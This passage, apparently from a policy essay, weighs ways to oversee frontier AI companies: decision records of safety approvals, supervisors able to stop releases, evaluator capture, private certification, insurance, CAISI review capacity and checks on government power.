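In the invented case, the reviewers' entries would show one approval. To release two features, the chief executive would have to go against that record and put his name on the decision. The supervisor could stop him if the model was capable enough to fall within the supervisor's powers.

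Any company could start publishing these records on its own, but giving outsiders the power to stop it would require a contract, and a company facing an expensive halt might withdraw from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision needs a law. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations likewise complain that voluntary access reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

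### What the records would show about motives

Decision records could be useful evidence of a leader's motives without mentioning them. They would show whether the leader heard an objection before choosing a release date or looked for a justification afterwards. They would also cover all the important decisions, so neither a company nor its critics could rely on a few messages picked from thousands.

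The pattern of a chief executive's errors would also be informative. One who is merely careless about approvals should sometimes tell the board that a feature is still waiting when the reviewers have already approved it. If careless mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the chance that ten in a row favor release is 1 in 1,024, so such a run would make simple carelessness very unlikely. It would not distinguish ambition from optimism or competitive pressure, since all three would bias errors toward release. To separate those, an investigator could search the records for comparable cases, as courts do when they test an employer's stated reason for a decision.

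In the earlier calculation about the 3 June release, proof of what the founder wanted raised the probability that the whole accusation was true only from about 13% to 15%. If records instead made it certain that any influence her wish had on her would have changed the date, the probability would rise to about 27%. Critics would therefore learn more from a complete log of decisions than from another interview revealing what she wanted.

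People will write respectable reasons if they know a supervisor will read them. The records would therefore be better evidence of what leaders knew and did than of what they felt. Journals as frank as Brockman's may also become rarer.

### Secrets, capture and paperwork

AI companies have real secrets, including ways to misuse their models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that when an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed outside audits, the trade group NetChoice objected that they could put trade secrets at risk. That risk is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to withhold it from a supervisor who is bound to secrecy. Some information, such as the number of objections a leader overruled, would also be of almost no use to competitors.

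Capture is harder to prevent. The people best able to evaluate a model have often worked for an AI company or hope to. Dan Hendrycks claims that several AI safety groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but felt they couldn't sign it without risking relationships or funding. His organization ran the statement, so he had reason to exaggerate its support, but the pressure he describes is plausible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, has a conflict of interest because one of its thirteen authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined Anthropic in August. *Who Can Say No?* discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted their plan. Readers can still judge both proposals on their merits, but a similar conflict would be unacceptable in an evaluator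 whose findings nobody else can check.

If AI companies could choose among private inspectors, a company in a hurry would pick the most lenient one unless strong safeguards prevented it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that volunteered would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects competing bodies to adapt faster than a central regulator, and the proposal includes safeguards to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

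Insurers don't need to know whether a founder is ambitious or merely overconfident, because they lose money after a disaster either way. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a carefully designed requirement to insure against catastrophes could make AI companies safer. But checks can also turn into paperwork. Trout cites critics who found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Decision records could become paperwork too if the company writes down objections only after it has made up its mind. Surprise interviews with the people who objected would make this harder.

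### Delay, and power in government

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that how well an approval requirement works depends on the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. Suppose CAISI can run two reviews at a time and each takes six weeks. It can then complete about 17 a year. If five companies each submit six models, about 13 will still be waiting at the end of the year, and officials will face pressure to approve them without proper review. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are so few companies to inspect, though they would still need enough staff.

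Delay has a downside even when it prevents some harm. A slow review can hold up a model that helps defenders repair their software, while a less careful developer abroad releases its own. An agency could limit the damage by letting companies make small changes without a new review, but the agency would then have to rely on them to classify each change honestly. The chief executive in the invented case could describe the unapproved features as minor.

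A government that can block any model also has great power over what people build and say with AI, and its leaders may want control as much as any founder does. An administration could punish a company that criticized it or favor one that gave it something. Altman has suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. If that happened, officials would be deciding whether to delay models from a company the government partly owned.

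Elections, courts and a free press place limits on officials that no founder faces, but they work slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor they propose order only a short emergency stop, with a quick right of appeal. The stop could be extended only if the separate independent body agreed. They would also publish the name and reasons of anyone who overrode a stop, and review decisions not to act. The same limits would suit a government agency. It could hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks on its own, but would have to persuade someone else to keep the model off the market for longer.
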